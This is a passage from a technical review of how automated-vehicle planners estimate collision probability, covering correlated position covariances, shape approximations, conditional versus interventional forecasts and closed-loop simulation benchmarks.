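Both effects occur with satellites. Two satellites fly through the same atmosphere, so an error in the estimated air density shifts the predicted positions of both. *Atmospheric Density Uncertainty Quantification for Satellite Conjunction Assessment* (2019) computed collision probabilities with and without this shared error. Including it raised the probability from 0.00009 to 0.0017 in one test case, but lowered it in cases with a larger miss distance. In all but one case, including it brought the estimate closer to the result of a Monte Carlo simulation.

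Correlation has the opposite effect when the cars' paths cross. Suppose the ego vehicle drives along $x$ and another car drives along $y$ towards the same crossing point. Each car's mean position is 6 metres short of that point, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along its path and none across it. Both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, so they overlap when both centres are within 3.25 metres of the crossing point. This requires both cars to be at least 2.75 metres ahead of their mean positions. If their errors are independent, the probability of overlap is 0.7 per cent. A correlation of +0.8 raises it to 4.6 per cent, because the cars then tend to arrive early together, and a correlation of −0.8 lowers it to less than 0.001 per cent.

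In this case the variances of the relative position never change. The correlation affects only the remaining entry of $\Sigma_r$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_x,r_y)=\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_1)+\operatorname{Cov}(x_2,y_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,x_2).$$

The 2021 network that predicts one number per pair has no term for $\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_2)$ and would give a probability of 0.7 per cent whatever the correlation. This is the strongest practical argument for predicting four separate cross-covariances, as Steiner and colleagues do, because vehicles' paths cross at roundabouts and intersections.

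### Which relative positions are collisions

Let $C$ be the set of relative positions at which the two outlines intersect. The overlap probability is the Gaussian density of $\mathbf r$ integrated over that set:

$$P_{\text{overlap}}=\int_{C}\mathcal N(\mathbf r;\boldsymbol\mu_r,\Sigma_r)\,d\mathbf r.$$

If the second car slides all the way round the first, always touching it and never turning, its centre traces the boundary of $C$. This region is the Minkowski sum of the two cars' shapes, the set of all points $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$ with $\mathbf a$ in one shape and $\mathbf b$ in the other. Strictly, one shape should be mirrored through its centre first, but a rectangle looks the same afterwards. The sum adds the second car's size to the first, so the second car can be treated as a point.

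For two parallel cars of 4.5 by 2 metres, $C$ is a rectangle of 9 by 4 metres. For perpendicular cars it is a square with sides of 6.5 metres, and at angles in between it is an octagon. If a car is parallel to the ego vehicle and its centre is 3 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's centre, there is a 1-metre gap between them. If the car turns on the spot by a little more than 30 degrees, the two overlap.

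An uncertain heading therefore adds a third dimension to the integral. With the ego vehicle's heading fixed and $\theta$ as the other car's heading,

$$P_{\text{overlap}}=\int p(\theta)\int_{C(\theta)}p(\mathbf r\mid\theta)\,d\mathbf r\,d\theta.$$

*A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) describes an earlier method that combines independent position densities for the two vehicles and ignores their orientation.

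### Computing the integral

Monte Carlo sampling does not require simplifying the vehicles' shapes. The program draws many relative positions and headings at random, tests each for overlap and reports the fraction that collide. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many samples. Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. For the pair with an overlap probability of 0.004 per cent, about two in three runs of 10,000 samples contain no collisions and therefore give an estimate of zero.

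The randomness also disrupts the planner. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* simulated the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times with 1,000 samples per estimate. The planner drove a different trajectory each time, and in four runs it reached a point where it could not find a permitted motion. An acceptable trajectory can become forbidden when the next set of samples gives a slightly higher estimate.

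Replacing each car with a circle that encloses it removes the heading from the problem, because rotating a circle doesn't change it. $C$ becomes a disc whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The resulting overlap probability is always too high, because the circles also cover space outside the cars, mostly at their sides. A car of 4.5 by 2 metres needs a circle with a radius of 2.46 metres. If two such cars pass each other with their centres 3.5 metres apart, their circles overlap even though there are 1.5 metres between the cars.

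Xu and colleagues simplify further. They replace the disc with everything on the near side of a straight line that touches it, which leaves a one-dimensional problem:

$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_r\rVert-R}{\sqrt{\mathbf d^{\top}\Sigma_r\,\mathbf d}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the sum of the radii, $\mathbf d$ is the unit vector from one mean position to the other, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The half-plane contains the disc, so using it raises the estimate again, but the result takes almost no time to compute.

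*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* bounds the overlap probability without integration. It draws an ellipse that contains the other car's centre with probability $p$, enlarges it by the Minkowski sum of the outlines, and keeps the ego vehicle's centre outside the enlarged region. The overlap probability is then at most $1-p$. This bound can be loose because $1-p$ includes the probability of errors that would take the other car further away. For the uncorrelated cars on the line, the tightest bound this method can give is 7.7 per cent, twice the true value.

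#### Several circles

A row of smaller circles fits a car much better than one large circle. To cover a rectangle of length $l$ and width $w$ with $N$ equal circles along its centreline, each needs a radius of

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{l}{2N}\right)^2+\frac{w^2}{4}}.$$

Three circles with a radius of 1.25 metres are enough to cover the 4.5 by 2 metre car, and they extend only 25 centimetres beyond each side.

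Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, covered the ego vehicle in this way but used a single circle for the other car, so the other car's heading didn't affect the result. They added the probabilities for the circles and subtracted those for the lens-shaped regions that would otherwise be counted twice. This gives an upper bound, and repeating the calculation with circles that fit inside the car gives a lower bound. In two simulated crossings, the bounds were never more than 8 percentage points apart. For one pair of circles, their formula took 0.17 milliseconds, while estimating the probability from 10,000 random samples took 56.3 milliseconds.

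The later work on optimization-based planning covers each car with several circles and treats the other car's heading as uncertain. For each relative position, it finds the ranges of headings at which a circle of one car touches a circle of the other, merges the ranges that overlap, and adds up the probability that the heading lies in one of them. This leaves an integral over position alone. Because the circles fully cover each car's rectangle, the estimate can't be too low, apart from small numerical errors. Three circles per car were enough in its tests. With two, the estimate for oncoming cars passing each other was up to ten percentage points higher than with three. With three circles, the method was about 23 times as fast as drawing 10,000 random samples. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) extends it to weight collisions by their severity.

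#### Ellipses

A single ellipse can replace the row of circles because it can be longer than it is wide, like a car. The smallest ellipse around a car of 4.5 by 2 metres extends 0.4 metres beyond each side and 0.9 metres beyond each end. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2021), in *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty*, express the overlap of two ellipsoids as a condition of the form $\mathbf r^{\top}A\,\mathbf r\le c$. For a Gaussian $\mathbf r$, the probability that this condition holds is an infinite series, and they found that the first few terms usually suffice. In a three-dimensional test, the series gave a probability of 0.0572 in 4.4 milliseconds, while numerical integration gave 0.0568 in 4.4 seconds.

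The close agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because the series treats $A$ and $c$ as constants, although both depend on the relative position. Integrating the Gaussian from that test over the ellipsoids they describe gives about 0.10, well above both figures.

A companion paper has a similar problem that is easier to check. In *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2021) consider two circles with radii of 0.2 metres, whose centres are 0.38 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each direction. The circles overlap at their mean positions, and the probability that they overlap is 0.43. The paper gives 0.1728 as the exact value and 0.1772 as its own upper bound. The closest value in its comparison of methods is 0.4280, which the paper dismisses as much too high. A planner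 that relied on the published bound would underestimate the probability by more than half.

#### MoCCA's moving circle

The newest of these methods returns to one circle per car, but the circle is smaller and movable. In *MoCCA*, Kern and Birkner (2026) slide each circle along its car's centreline to the point nearest the other car, where they expect contact. Each circle's radius is 0.71 times its car's width. If the other car's circle is far from that car's centre, an error in heading also moves the circle sideways, so the method adds this movement to the position covariance. It then integrates over a disc, as with fixed circles.

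Kern and Birkner timed four methods on one computer:

| Method | Mean time per estimate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 samples | 13.5 ms | random, either way |
| One enclosing circle | 0.038 ms | too high |
| Several circles | 0.601 ms | too high |
| MoCCA | 0.045 ms | either way |

These differences matter because a planner needs many estimates. Checking 15 candidate trajectories at 25 instants against 24 other road users, with six modes each, requires 54,000 integrals. At the speeds in the table, they would take 2.4 seconds with MoCCA, 32 seconds with several circles and 12 minutes with Monte Carlo sampling. Even with the fast methods, a planner would have to discard distant road users first and run many calculations in parallel.

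MoCCA gives up the guarantee in exchange for speed. Its small circles leave the ends of the cars uncovered, and an uncovered end can swing into the other car if the heading is wrong. In the hardest case Kern and Birkner tested, two cars pass with 1.1 metres between them, which leaves 0.19 metres between their circles, and the heading has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees). MoCCA could then miss up to 49.6 percentage points of collision probability. This upper bound is the calculated probability that the heading is far enough off for an uncovered part to make contact. With a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, which is more plausible for a car on a marked road, the same formula gives 0.07 percentage points.

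When heading uncertainty is small, MoCCA overestimates the overlap probability instead. In the same passing manoeuvre, it gave 0.325, while Monte Carlo sampling with the true rectangles gave 0.023. Kern and Birkner also propose a safety margin that limits the missed probability to 0.3 per cent. For their cars, the margin is about 15 centimetres at a heading standard deviation of 0.1 radians but 41 metres at 0.5 radians, so it is useful only where the underestimate was already small.

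### Using a correlated covariance in these methods

Most of these methods can use predicted pair covariances, although none was built for them. Xu and colleagues' formula, Paiola and colleagues' integral and the series for ellipsoids all accept any valid covariance for the relative position, so the only change is to replace $\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22}$ with the full $\Sigma_r$. Monte Carlo sampling draws both positions together from the pair density instead of drawing them separately.

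MoCCA's derivation starts from uncorrelated errors in $x$, $y$ and heading, but its next step produces correlated errors, which the method handles by rotating the axes until the correlation disappears. The same steps would apply to correlated input errors.

The methods with several circles need a small modification to handle correlation between $x$ and $y$. Their formulas multiply separate densities for $x$ and $y$, and rotating the axes to remove the correlation is awkward when the circles lie along the car. In the version with uncertain headings, a correlated Gaussian could replace the product without other changes, because the ranges of colliding headings depend only on geometry. The method would still be guaranteed not to underestimate the probability, because that guarantee depends on the circles containing the cars.

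In 2011, Du Toit and Burdick had already proposed a formulation, in *Probabilistic Collision Checking with Chance Constraints*, that lets the positions of robot and obstacle depend on each other. To make it fast, they evaluate the joint density at a single point and multiply by the robot's size, which works only for objects much smaller than the uncertainty in their positions. For the two cars on the line, this kind of approximation gives an overlap probability of 0.3 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent without correlation, and practically zero with a correlation of 0.8. Correlation makes the approximation worse because it narrows the density while the cars stay the same size. In simulated flights by Thomas and colleagues, a drone that relied on this approximation crashed in every run at the two lowest noise levels.

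### Adding up the modes

With several modes, the planner computes an overlap probability $P_k$ for each and weights it by the probability $w_k$ of that mode:

$$P_{\text{overlap}}=\sum_k w_k P_k.$$

If the entering car goes first with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7, and these modes lead to overlap with the ego vehicle with probabilities 0.4 and 0.001, the total probability of overlap is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.001$, or about 12 per cent. Each mode, going first or waiting, needs its own $\boldsymbol\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$.

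Xu and colleagues use only the most likely mode instead of this sum. They argue that a weighted sum can understate the risk when an unlikely manoeuvre is dangerous. But their rule would give 0.1 per cent in this example, since waiting is the more likely manoeuvre. They note that the covariance grows when two manoeuvres are about equally likely, which makes the planner more cautious. That growth comes from disagreement about the car's present state, however, and two manoeuvres can look the same until the driver commits to one, so the covariance may not grow before then. Their vehicle had no collisions in simulated trials at an intersection without signals. The weighted sum is still the correct probability, provided that the weights are right.

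### What the calculation takes for granted

The largest reductions from correlation depend on the thin tails of the Gaussian. A Laplace density with the same mean and variance falls off more slowly in the tails. For the uncorrelated cars on the line, it gives an overlap probability of 4.1 per cent, close to the Gaussian's 3.9. With a correlation of 0.8, it gives 0.19 per cent, while the Gaussian gives 0.004. The correlation therefore lowers the probability by a factor of about 20 under the Laplace density and about 1,000 under the Gaussian. Few recordings contain errors of four standard deviations, so it is hard to tell from data which tail is right.

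Errors in the cars' dimensions also matter more when the correlation is high. Xu and colleagues take the dimensions as known or estimate them from camera images. If the two cars on the line overlap at 5.5 metres instead of 5, the probability rises from 3.9 to 5.6 per cent without correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, the same change makes the probability five times as high as it was at 5 metres.

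The covariance must also cover the right errors. Steiner and colleagues trained their network on drone recordings, so its matrices describe the forecast errors when an overhead camera has tracked every car. An automated vehicle observes other cars through its own sensors and also estimates its own position, which adds errors, some of them shared. If the ego vehicle estimates its own position half a metre too far along the road, it places every car it observes half a metre too far along too, and the two errors cancel in the relative position. Adding the ego vehicle's localization covariance to the other car's, as Xu and colleagues do, can therefore count an error that doesn't affect the gap. Tolksdorf and colleagues leave out the ego vehicle's covariance because they consider its position much better known than the other car's.

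The 4 by 4 matrix contains no headings, although the shape of $C$ depends on them. The simplest remedy is to give each heading its own mean and variance and treat it as independent of position, as the work with several circles does. This is wrong on a bend, where heading changes with position. On a ring with a radius of 15 metres, a car that is 2 metres further along than forecast has also turned 8 degrees further. A planner could instead read the heading off the predicted path at each possible position, which captures this link but fails if the driver leaves the path. The most general solution is to have the network predict headings together with positions. The matrix for two cars would then be 6 by 6, with 21 distinct entries instead of ten.

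Velocity affects the severity of an impact and the probability of a collision over a period of time, but not whether two vehicles overlap at a single instant. Adding a speed for each vehicle makes the covariance matrix 8 by 8, with 36 distinct entries. Predicted positions at successive instants are not enough to calculate the uncertainty in these speeds, because it also depends on how errors at different times vary together, which Steiner and colleagues' network does not predict.

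## Replacing the predicted ego vehicle with a candidate trajectory

Steiner and colleagues' network learned from recordings of human drivers, so its pair densities describe what a driver in the ego vehicle's place would probably do. But the planner may choose a candidate trajectory that few drivers would follow. When it replaces the ego vehicle's forecast with such a candidate, it has to decide what to do with the other car's forecast.

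The simplest choice is to replace the predicted ego position with the candidate's position $\mathbf c$ at a given time and keep the other car's marginal forecast. Because $\mathbf c$ is fixed, it has no variance and no covariance with the other car's position. $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{12}$ therefore become zero, and the covariance of the relative position reduces to $\Sigma_{22}$. The cross-covariance, which was the reason for predicting pairs, no longer affects the result.

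### Conditioning on the candidate

The planner can instead use the pair density to work out where the other car tends to be when the ego vehicle ends up at $\mathbf c$. For a Gaussian pair, the other car's position then has another Gaussian density, with

$$\boldsymbol\mu_{2|c}=\boldsymbol\mu_2+\Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}(\mathbf c-\boldsymbol\mu_1),\qquad
\Sigma_{2|c}=\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}.$$

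The mean moves in proportion to the distance between the candidate and the ego vehicle's forecast position, while the covariance shrinks by the same amount for every candidate. The overlap probability follows as before from the relative position's mean, $\boldsymbol\mu_{2|c}-\mathbf c$, and covariance, $\Sigma_{2|c}$. This takes little computation with MAP-Former's output because, when the ego vehicle comes first in the pair, $\Sigma_{2|c}$ depends only on the entry $f$ of $L$ and the last two entries of $D$.

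Suppose a car is following the ego vehicle with 12 metres between their centres, and both are driving at 9 metres per second. The forecast for two seconds ahead puts the ego vehicle at 30 metres and the follower at 18. Each position has a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Both cars are 5 metres long, so they overlap if their centres are within 5 metres of each other. If the ego vehicle drives as forecast, the overlap probability is 0.3 per cent.

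The planner now considers a candidate that brakes hard and has the ego vehicle standing at 20 metres. With the follower's marginal forecast, which still has a mean of 18 metres, the overlap probability is 73 per cent. Conditioning moves the follower's mean to $18+0.8\times(20-30)=10$ metres and reduces its standard deviation to $4\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=2.4$ metres. The overlap probability is then 2 per cent. (A planner that moved the ego vehicle's mean to 20 metres but kept the whole pair covariance would get 88 per cent. That figure is meaningless, because it adds a driver's indecision to a plan that is already fixed.)

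Conditioning also changes the weights of the modes. The planner multiplies each weight by the density that the mode assigns to $\mathbf c$, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the earlier roundabout example, the entering car goes first with probability 0.3, and the ego vehicle is then 8 metres further back than if the entering car waits. Suppose the ego vehicle's position has a standard deviation of 2 metres within each mode, and the candidate follows the ego vehicle's mean position in the "waits" mode. Conditioning then reduces the probability that the entering car goes first from 0.3 to about 1 in 7,000, which amounts to assuming that the other driver will give way if the ego vehicle takes the gap.

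### Reaction or common cause

Whether 73 or 2 per cent is closer to the truth depends on why the two positions are correlated in the recordings. Followers react to the brake lights in front of them, and if that explains the whole correlation, braking the ego vehicle will slow the follower too. But both drivers may have slowed independently for a red light ahead. In that case, the correlation is no reason to expect the follower to slow if the ego vehicle brakes while the light is green.

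A conditional forecast predicts how other road users will move given that the ego vehicle is observed to follow a certain trajectory. An interventional forecast predicts how they will move if the planner makes the ego vehicle follow that trajectory. Planning requires the interventional forecast, which cannot be determined from a pair density alone.

For the two cars, the gap can be calculated from $\beta$, the distance the follower's expected position shifts for each metre the planner moves the ego vehicle. The rest of the correlation comes from common causes, so the follower's position has a mean of $18-10\beta$ metres and a variance of $16-25.6\beta+16\beta^2$ square metres.

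| Part of the correlation due to reaction | $\beta$ | Follower's mean | Standard deviation | Overlap probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 10 m | 2.4 m | 2% |
| Three quarters | 0.6 | 12 m | 2.5 m | 12% |
| Half | 0.4 | 14 m | 2.9 m | 36% |
| One quarter | 0.2 | 16 m | 3.4 m | 61% |
| None | 0 | 18 m | 4.0 m | 73% |

The same covariance matrix fits all five rows. More recordings of the same kind would make the matrix more accurate without showing which row applies.

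Conditioning can badly underestimate the risk when the two cars swap places. The ego vehicle is now the car behind, forecast at 18 metres, and the other car is forecast at 30. A candidate trajectory that accelerates puts the ego vehicle at 28 metres. By symmetry, the marginal forecast again gives an overlap probability of 73 per cent. Conditioning gives 2 per cent, because the formula moves the car in front forward to 38 metres. But drivers rarely speed up because the car behind them does, so this time 73 per cent is about right.

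*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera et al., 2023) describes the same problem for an automated vehicle stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind moves off when the car in front does. A forecaster that conditions on the ego vehicle moving off will therefore predict that the car in front moves too, and a plan that would hit that car will look safe.

Measures of how strongly one driver influences another can have the same weakness. The method in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) is meant to predict what another road user will do if the ego vehicle takes a given action. It measures influence as the divergence between the conditional and marginal forecasts. Averaged over everything the ego vehicle might do, this divergence equals the mutual information between the two futures, which is the same in both directions and so can't show which road user is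 reacting to the other.

### A test of the difference

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, compared the two kinds of forecast in a simulation where they could control both cars. A human-driven car travelling at 8 metres per second and a robot car travelling at 5 metres per second each start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. Both normally follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed, with random noise added. The car that would arrive later gives way. The human driver would arrive after 1.9 seconds and the robot car after 3, so the robot car should yield. In the plan being tested, the robot car instead accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second, and arrives after 1.75 seconds.

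The conditional forecast predicts that the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka forced the robot car to carry out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and drivers who did yield started braking much later than forecast. The forecast was wrong because it treated the robot car's acceleration as evidence that the human driver had yielded. That inference works when the robot car follows its normal rules, because it is then unlikely to accelerate like this unless the other car is already giving way, but it fails when the acceleration is forced.

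The difference comes down to one factor. Let $\mathbf e_t$ and $\mathbf o_t$ be the positions of the ego vehicle and the other car at step $t$, and suppose that neither driver can respond to the other within a single step. Then

$$p(\mathbf o_{1:T}\mid\mathbf e_{1:T})\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(\mathbf o_t\mid\mathbf e_{<t},\mathbf o_{<t})\;p(\mathbf e_t\mid\mathbf e_{<t},\mathbf o_{<t}),$$

$$p(\mathbf o_{1:T}\mid do(\mathbf e_{1:T}))=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(\mathbf o_t\mid\mathbf e_{<t},\mathbf o_{<t}).$$

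The notation $do$ marks an intervention. The extra factor in the conditional forecast describes how a human driver in the ego vehicle would respond to the other car. It gives more weight to futures of the other car that would have led that driver to carry out the plan. A planner has already fixed the ego vehicle's motion, so this factor must be removed.

Forecasting models score higher on standard accuracy tests when they use the ego vehicle's future to predict other road users' motion, even where those road users could not be reacting to it. MotionLM, which Seff and colleagues developed at Waymo, predicts the motion of several road users in half-second steps. Revealing the ego vehicle's recorded future to the model one step at a time raised its average precision by 3.7 per cent over the marginal forecast, which is made without that future. Revealing the whole future at once raised it by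 8.2 per cent. Seff and colleagues attribute the higher score largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions to the ego vehicle.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka found a similar leak in Trajectron++, an established forecaster. They analysed two-second forecasts using Shapley values, which divide an improvement among the inputs that contributed to it. About 40 per cent of the improvement in final position error came from the ego vehicle's future beyond those two seconds, which nobody could have reacted to yet. Closing the leak barely changed the position errors but raised the negative log-likelihood from 1.61 to 1.77 (lower is better). A benchmark that ranks forecasters by likelihood would therefore rank the leaking version higher, even though it is less suitable for planning.

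Closing the leak doesn't remove hidden common causes. If a network has learned that cars usually brake for a hazard it cannot see, it will treat the ego vehicle's braking as evidence of such a hazard and predict that the follower brakes too. MotionLM receives traffic light states as input, which removes one hidden cause, but Seff and colleagues do not claim that it models causal relationships. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise notes that giving a simulator an action as input does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

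### Reaction time and unusual candidates

Even if the follower's whole correlation with the ego vehicle comes from reacting to it, an overlap probability of 2 per cent is too low for a candidate that brakes suddenly. To be at 10 metres after two seconds, the follower would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared from the start. But Seff and colleagues cite evidence that unimpaired drivers need at least half a second to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. If the follower brakes at 5 metres per second squared after half a second, it reaches 12.4 metres, and the overlap probability is 14 per cent with the same standard deviation of 2.4 metres. If it brakes at the same rate after one second, it reaches 15.5 metres and the probability is 58 per cent.

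The pair density misses this delay because it has a separate covariance matrix for each instant. Conditioning at two seconds uses only the candidate's position at that instant, not its motion before or after. Suppose one candidate brakes gently from the start, while another keeps its speed for 0.8 seconds and then makes an emergency stop. Both can put the ego vehicle at 24 metres after two seconds, so both produce the same forecast for the following vehicle, even though the follower's driver has much less warning in the emergency stop.

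A larger matrix could include the covariances between instants. For two cars and 25 instants, it would have 100 rows and 5,050 distinct entries per mode. Conditioning on the whole candidate would then use its full shape. However, it would also let the end of the plan influence the follower's position at the beginning, the leak that Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka identified. A forecaster that moves all cars forward together in short steps avoids both problems, because each driver responds to all of the ego vehicle's motion so far but not to its future motion.

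The method is also less reliable for unusual candidates. The braking candidate is 2.5 standard deviations behind the ego vehicle's forecast position, and the forecast probability of the ego vehicle being that far back is only 0.6 per cent. The training data will have included few comparable cases, so the conditioning formula extrapolates linearly from ordinary driving to emergency braking. The resulting standard deviation stays at 2.4 metres however extreme the candidate is, although the forecast should become less certain. Planners make this worse by searching for candidates with low estimated risk, because they may find ones that appear safe only because the forecast is wrong. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka recommend a separate check that detects plans unlike the training data.

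### Forecasters that take the plan as an input

Steiner and colleagues considered giving their network the ego vehicle's future but decided against it. They accept that this can be valid for planning a single vehicle's trajectory, but they wanted to forecast the whole scene without focusing on one road user. They also argue that this does not reflect real driving, which "requires multidirectional responses". They rejected providing only the ego vehicle's final position as well, because over five seconds this would reveal how an interaction ends.

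Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *INTERACT*. They say that a forecast that doesn't depend on the plan implicitly assumes that nobody will react to the plan. This makes the planner too cautious, and it may never find a gap, however accurate the forecasts are.

The two-car simulation showed that the worry about revealing how an interaction ends is justified, but it does not apply to a forecaster that receives the plan step by step. The point about multidirectional responses is harder to answer. A candidate's collision probability describes a vehicle that carries out the whole plan whatever happens, whereas the actual ego vehicle will keep replanning in response to others. Still, leaving the plan out does not free a forecast from assumptions about the ego vehicle's motion, since MAP-Former's densities already assume that it moves like a typical driver in the recordings.

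INTERACT builds on SMART, a forecaster that, like MotionLM, predicts the motion of all road users in half-second steps. After each step, INTERACT replaces the ego vehicle's predicted motion with the planned motion, and the other road users respond to it in the next step. This procedure omits the factor for the ego vehicle's own behaviour, so it corresponds to the formula for an intervention, which is better for planning than conditioning, although Distelzweig and colleagues call the procedure exact conditioning.

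Running the forecaster for every candidate trajectory would take too long, so INTERACT makes one forecast for each of five "anchors", trajectories that represent different intentions, such as an early or late lane change. It then improves each anchor through ten rounds of 24 variations, with a penalty that keeps the variations close to the anchor so that the forecast remains valid. Without the penalty, the vehicle made more progress along the route, but the share of scenes in which it kept a sufficient time to collision fell by 6.3 percentage points on a set of difficult scenes and by 6.7 points on a set of 30 lane changes. This is direct evidence that a planner will exploit a forecast outside the range where it holds, although the 6.7-point drop is only two of the 30 lane changes.

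Distelzweig and colleagues also tested how much the planner gains from forecasts that respond to its plan. When they used the same forecaster without the plan, the overall score rose by 0.14 points out of 100 on the difficult scenes but fell by 4.36 points, from 89.07, on the lane changes. The drop came from slower progress, as the vehicle caused no collisions in the lane changes with either forecast. Responsive forecasts thus made the vehicle less hesitant in these tests but not measurably safer.

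Predictions conditioned on a candidate trajectory can also make a planner overconfident. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) also uses SMART, but turns its forecasts into collision probabilities. For each group of similar candidates, the method samples several futures of the other cars, places a Gaussian with a preset covariance around each predicted position, and integrates it over the positions where the cars would collide. The paper compares five planners in 20 simulated on-ramp merges, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

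| Forecast used by the planner | Collisions in 20 merges | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the plan | 2 | 11.5 s |
| Responds only to the previously chosen plan | 5 | 7.8 s |
| Responds to each candidate, most likely future only | 4 | 7.5 s |
| Responds to each candidate, mode weights fixed over time | 3 | 9.1 s |
| Responds to each candidate, mode weights change over time | 0 | 8.3 s |

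Three of the four planners with responsive forecasts collided more often than the planner whose forecast ignored the plan. Mustafa and colleagues explain that these three predicted that the other drivers would yield, and so underestimated the collision probability. The full method did best, with no collisions in 20 runs, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

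None of these planners uses a cross-covariance between the ego vehicle and another car. Once the forecast responds to the candidate, the ego vehicle's intentions are no longer uncertain, so another car's forecast error cannot be correlated with them. The planner needs the other car's mean and covariance for that candidate.

### Planning as a game

Game-based planners assume that other drivers pursue goals and calculate how they would respond, instead of learning reactions from correlations in recordings. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, built an early planner of this kind for merging into gaps shorter than the car. It compares the other driver's behaviour with a forecast made as if the ego vehicle were absent, and attributes any difference to the ego vehicle. Isele acknowledges that the driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead,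 so a common cause can lead to wrong attributions in this planner too.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) introduced Bayesian iterative best response, which starts from marginal forecasts. Each surrounding road user has five possible trajectories with weights, and the ego vehicle has 128 candidates. For each road user in turn, the program gives more weight to trajectories that avoid collisions, make progress and are comfortable, given the current weights of everyone else's trajectories. After ten rounds, it picks the best candidate for the ego vehicle. It also checks whether each driver's actual motion fits the reweighted forecast better than the original. If it doesn't, the weights change more slowly and the planner relies more on the original forecast.

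The method did worse when it started from joint forecasts instead of marginal ones. Its score fell from 89.79 to 81.85 on mostly routine scenes and from 55.59 to 49.37 on a set of unusual ones. The paper's explanation is that a joint forecast already fixes who yields to whom, so the planner can't choose a better outcome. The joint and marginal forecasters also differed in design, which may have contributed to the drop. But the explanation would apply equally to MAP-Former's joint modes, because each combines the other cars' behaviour with one behaviour of the ego vehicle.

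The reactions in such a game are only as realistic as the goals it assigns to drivers. A driver who is distracted, or who doesn't care about a close pass, will not choose the trajectory the game predicts. The confidence check can correct for this only after the driver has started to behave unexpectedly.

### Reactions in simulated traffic

Planners of this kind need closed-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle carries out its plan and the other cars respond. Recorded traffic cannot provide this because the cars move the same way whatever the ego vehicle does. Wang and colleagues note that forecasting benchmarks typically test only forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan.

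In the standard version of nuPlan, the simulator behind most of these scores, the other cars follow the intelligent driver model. They speed up and slow down along their lanes but never swerve to make room. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a network trained on recordings. With this change, the Predictive Driver Model, the simple planner with fifteen candidates, dropped from 75.19 to 67.33 on difficult scenes, but its score on randomly chosen scenes changed by only about one point.

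The choice of simulated drivers can reverse a comparison between planners. *Driving is a Game* tested its method against a simpler planner that uses the same candidates but assumes other cars keep a constant velocity. In the 30 lane changes, the game-based planner scored lower than the simpler one with rule-based traffic (81.17 versus 84.07) but higher with learned traffic (70.03 versus 63.40). INTERACT's published scores all come from rule-based traffic, so its advantage in lane changes might be larger or smaller with more realistic drivers.

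Simulated drivers are hard to check because each recording shows the response to only one ego trajectory. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic responding to a chosen manoeuvre, therefore relied on human judges, who preferred its reactions in 96.0 per cent of comparisons. This shows that the reactions look plausible, but estimating a collision probability requires more precision. In the braking example, the probability of overlap is 14 per cent if the follower reacts after half a second and 58 per cent if it reacts after a full second, although both reactions would probably look plausible on video.

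## From one instant and one pair to a whole trajectory in traffic

A five-second forecast with five positions per second gives the planner 25 overlap probabilities for each road user around it. If each of the 25 is 1 per cent, the trajectory collision probability, which is the probability of at least one collision along the way, could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent.

If the probability of overlap is 1 per cent at each of 25 instants, the probability of overlap at one or more of them depends on how the overlaps are related. It is 1 per cent if the same futures lead to overlap at all 25 instants. This can happen when the ego vehicle creeps past a long parked lorry and it is uncertain how far the lorry sticks out into the lane, because the two overlap either during the whole pass or not at all. The probability is 25 per cent if no future leads to overlap at more than one instant, because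 the 25 probabilities then add up. If the overlaps were independent, it would be $1-0.99^{25}$, or 22 per cent.

Adding up the probabilities never gives too low a result for the instants checked, because the sum counts every colliding future at least once. This rule is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The highest single probability is a lower limit. With $E_t$ for overlap at instant $t$,

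$$\max_t P(E_t)\;\le\;P(E_1\text{ or }E_2\text{ or}\dots\text{or }E_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t}P(E_t).$$

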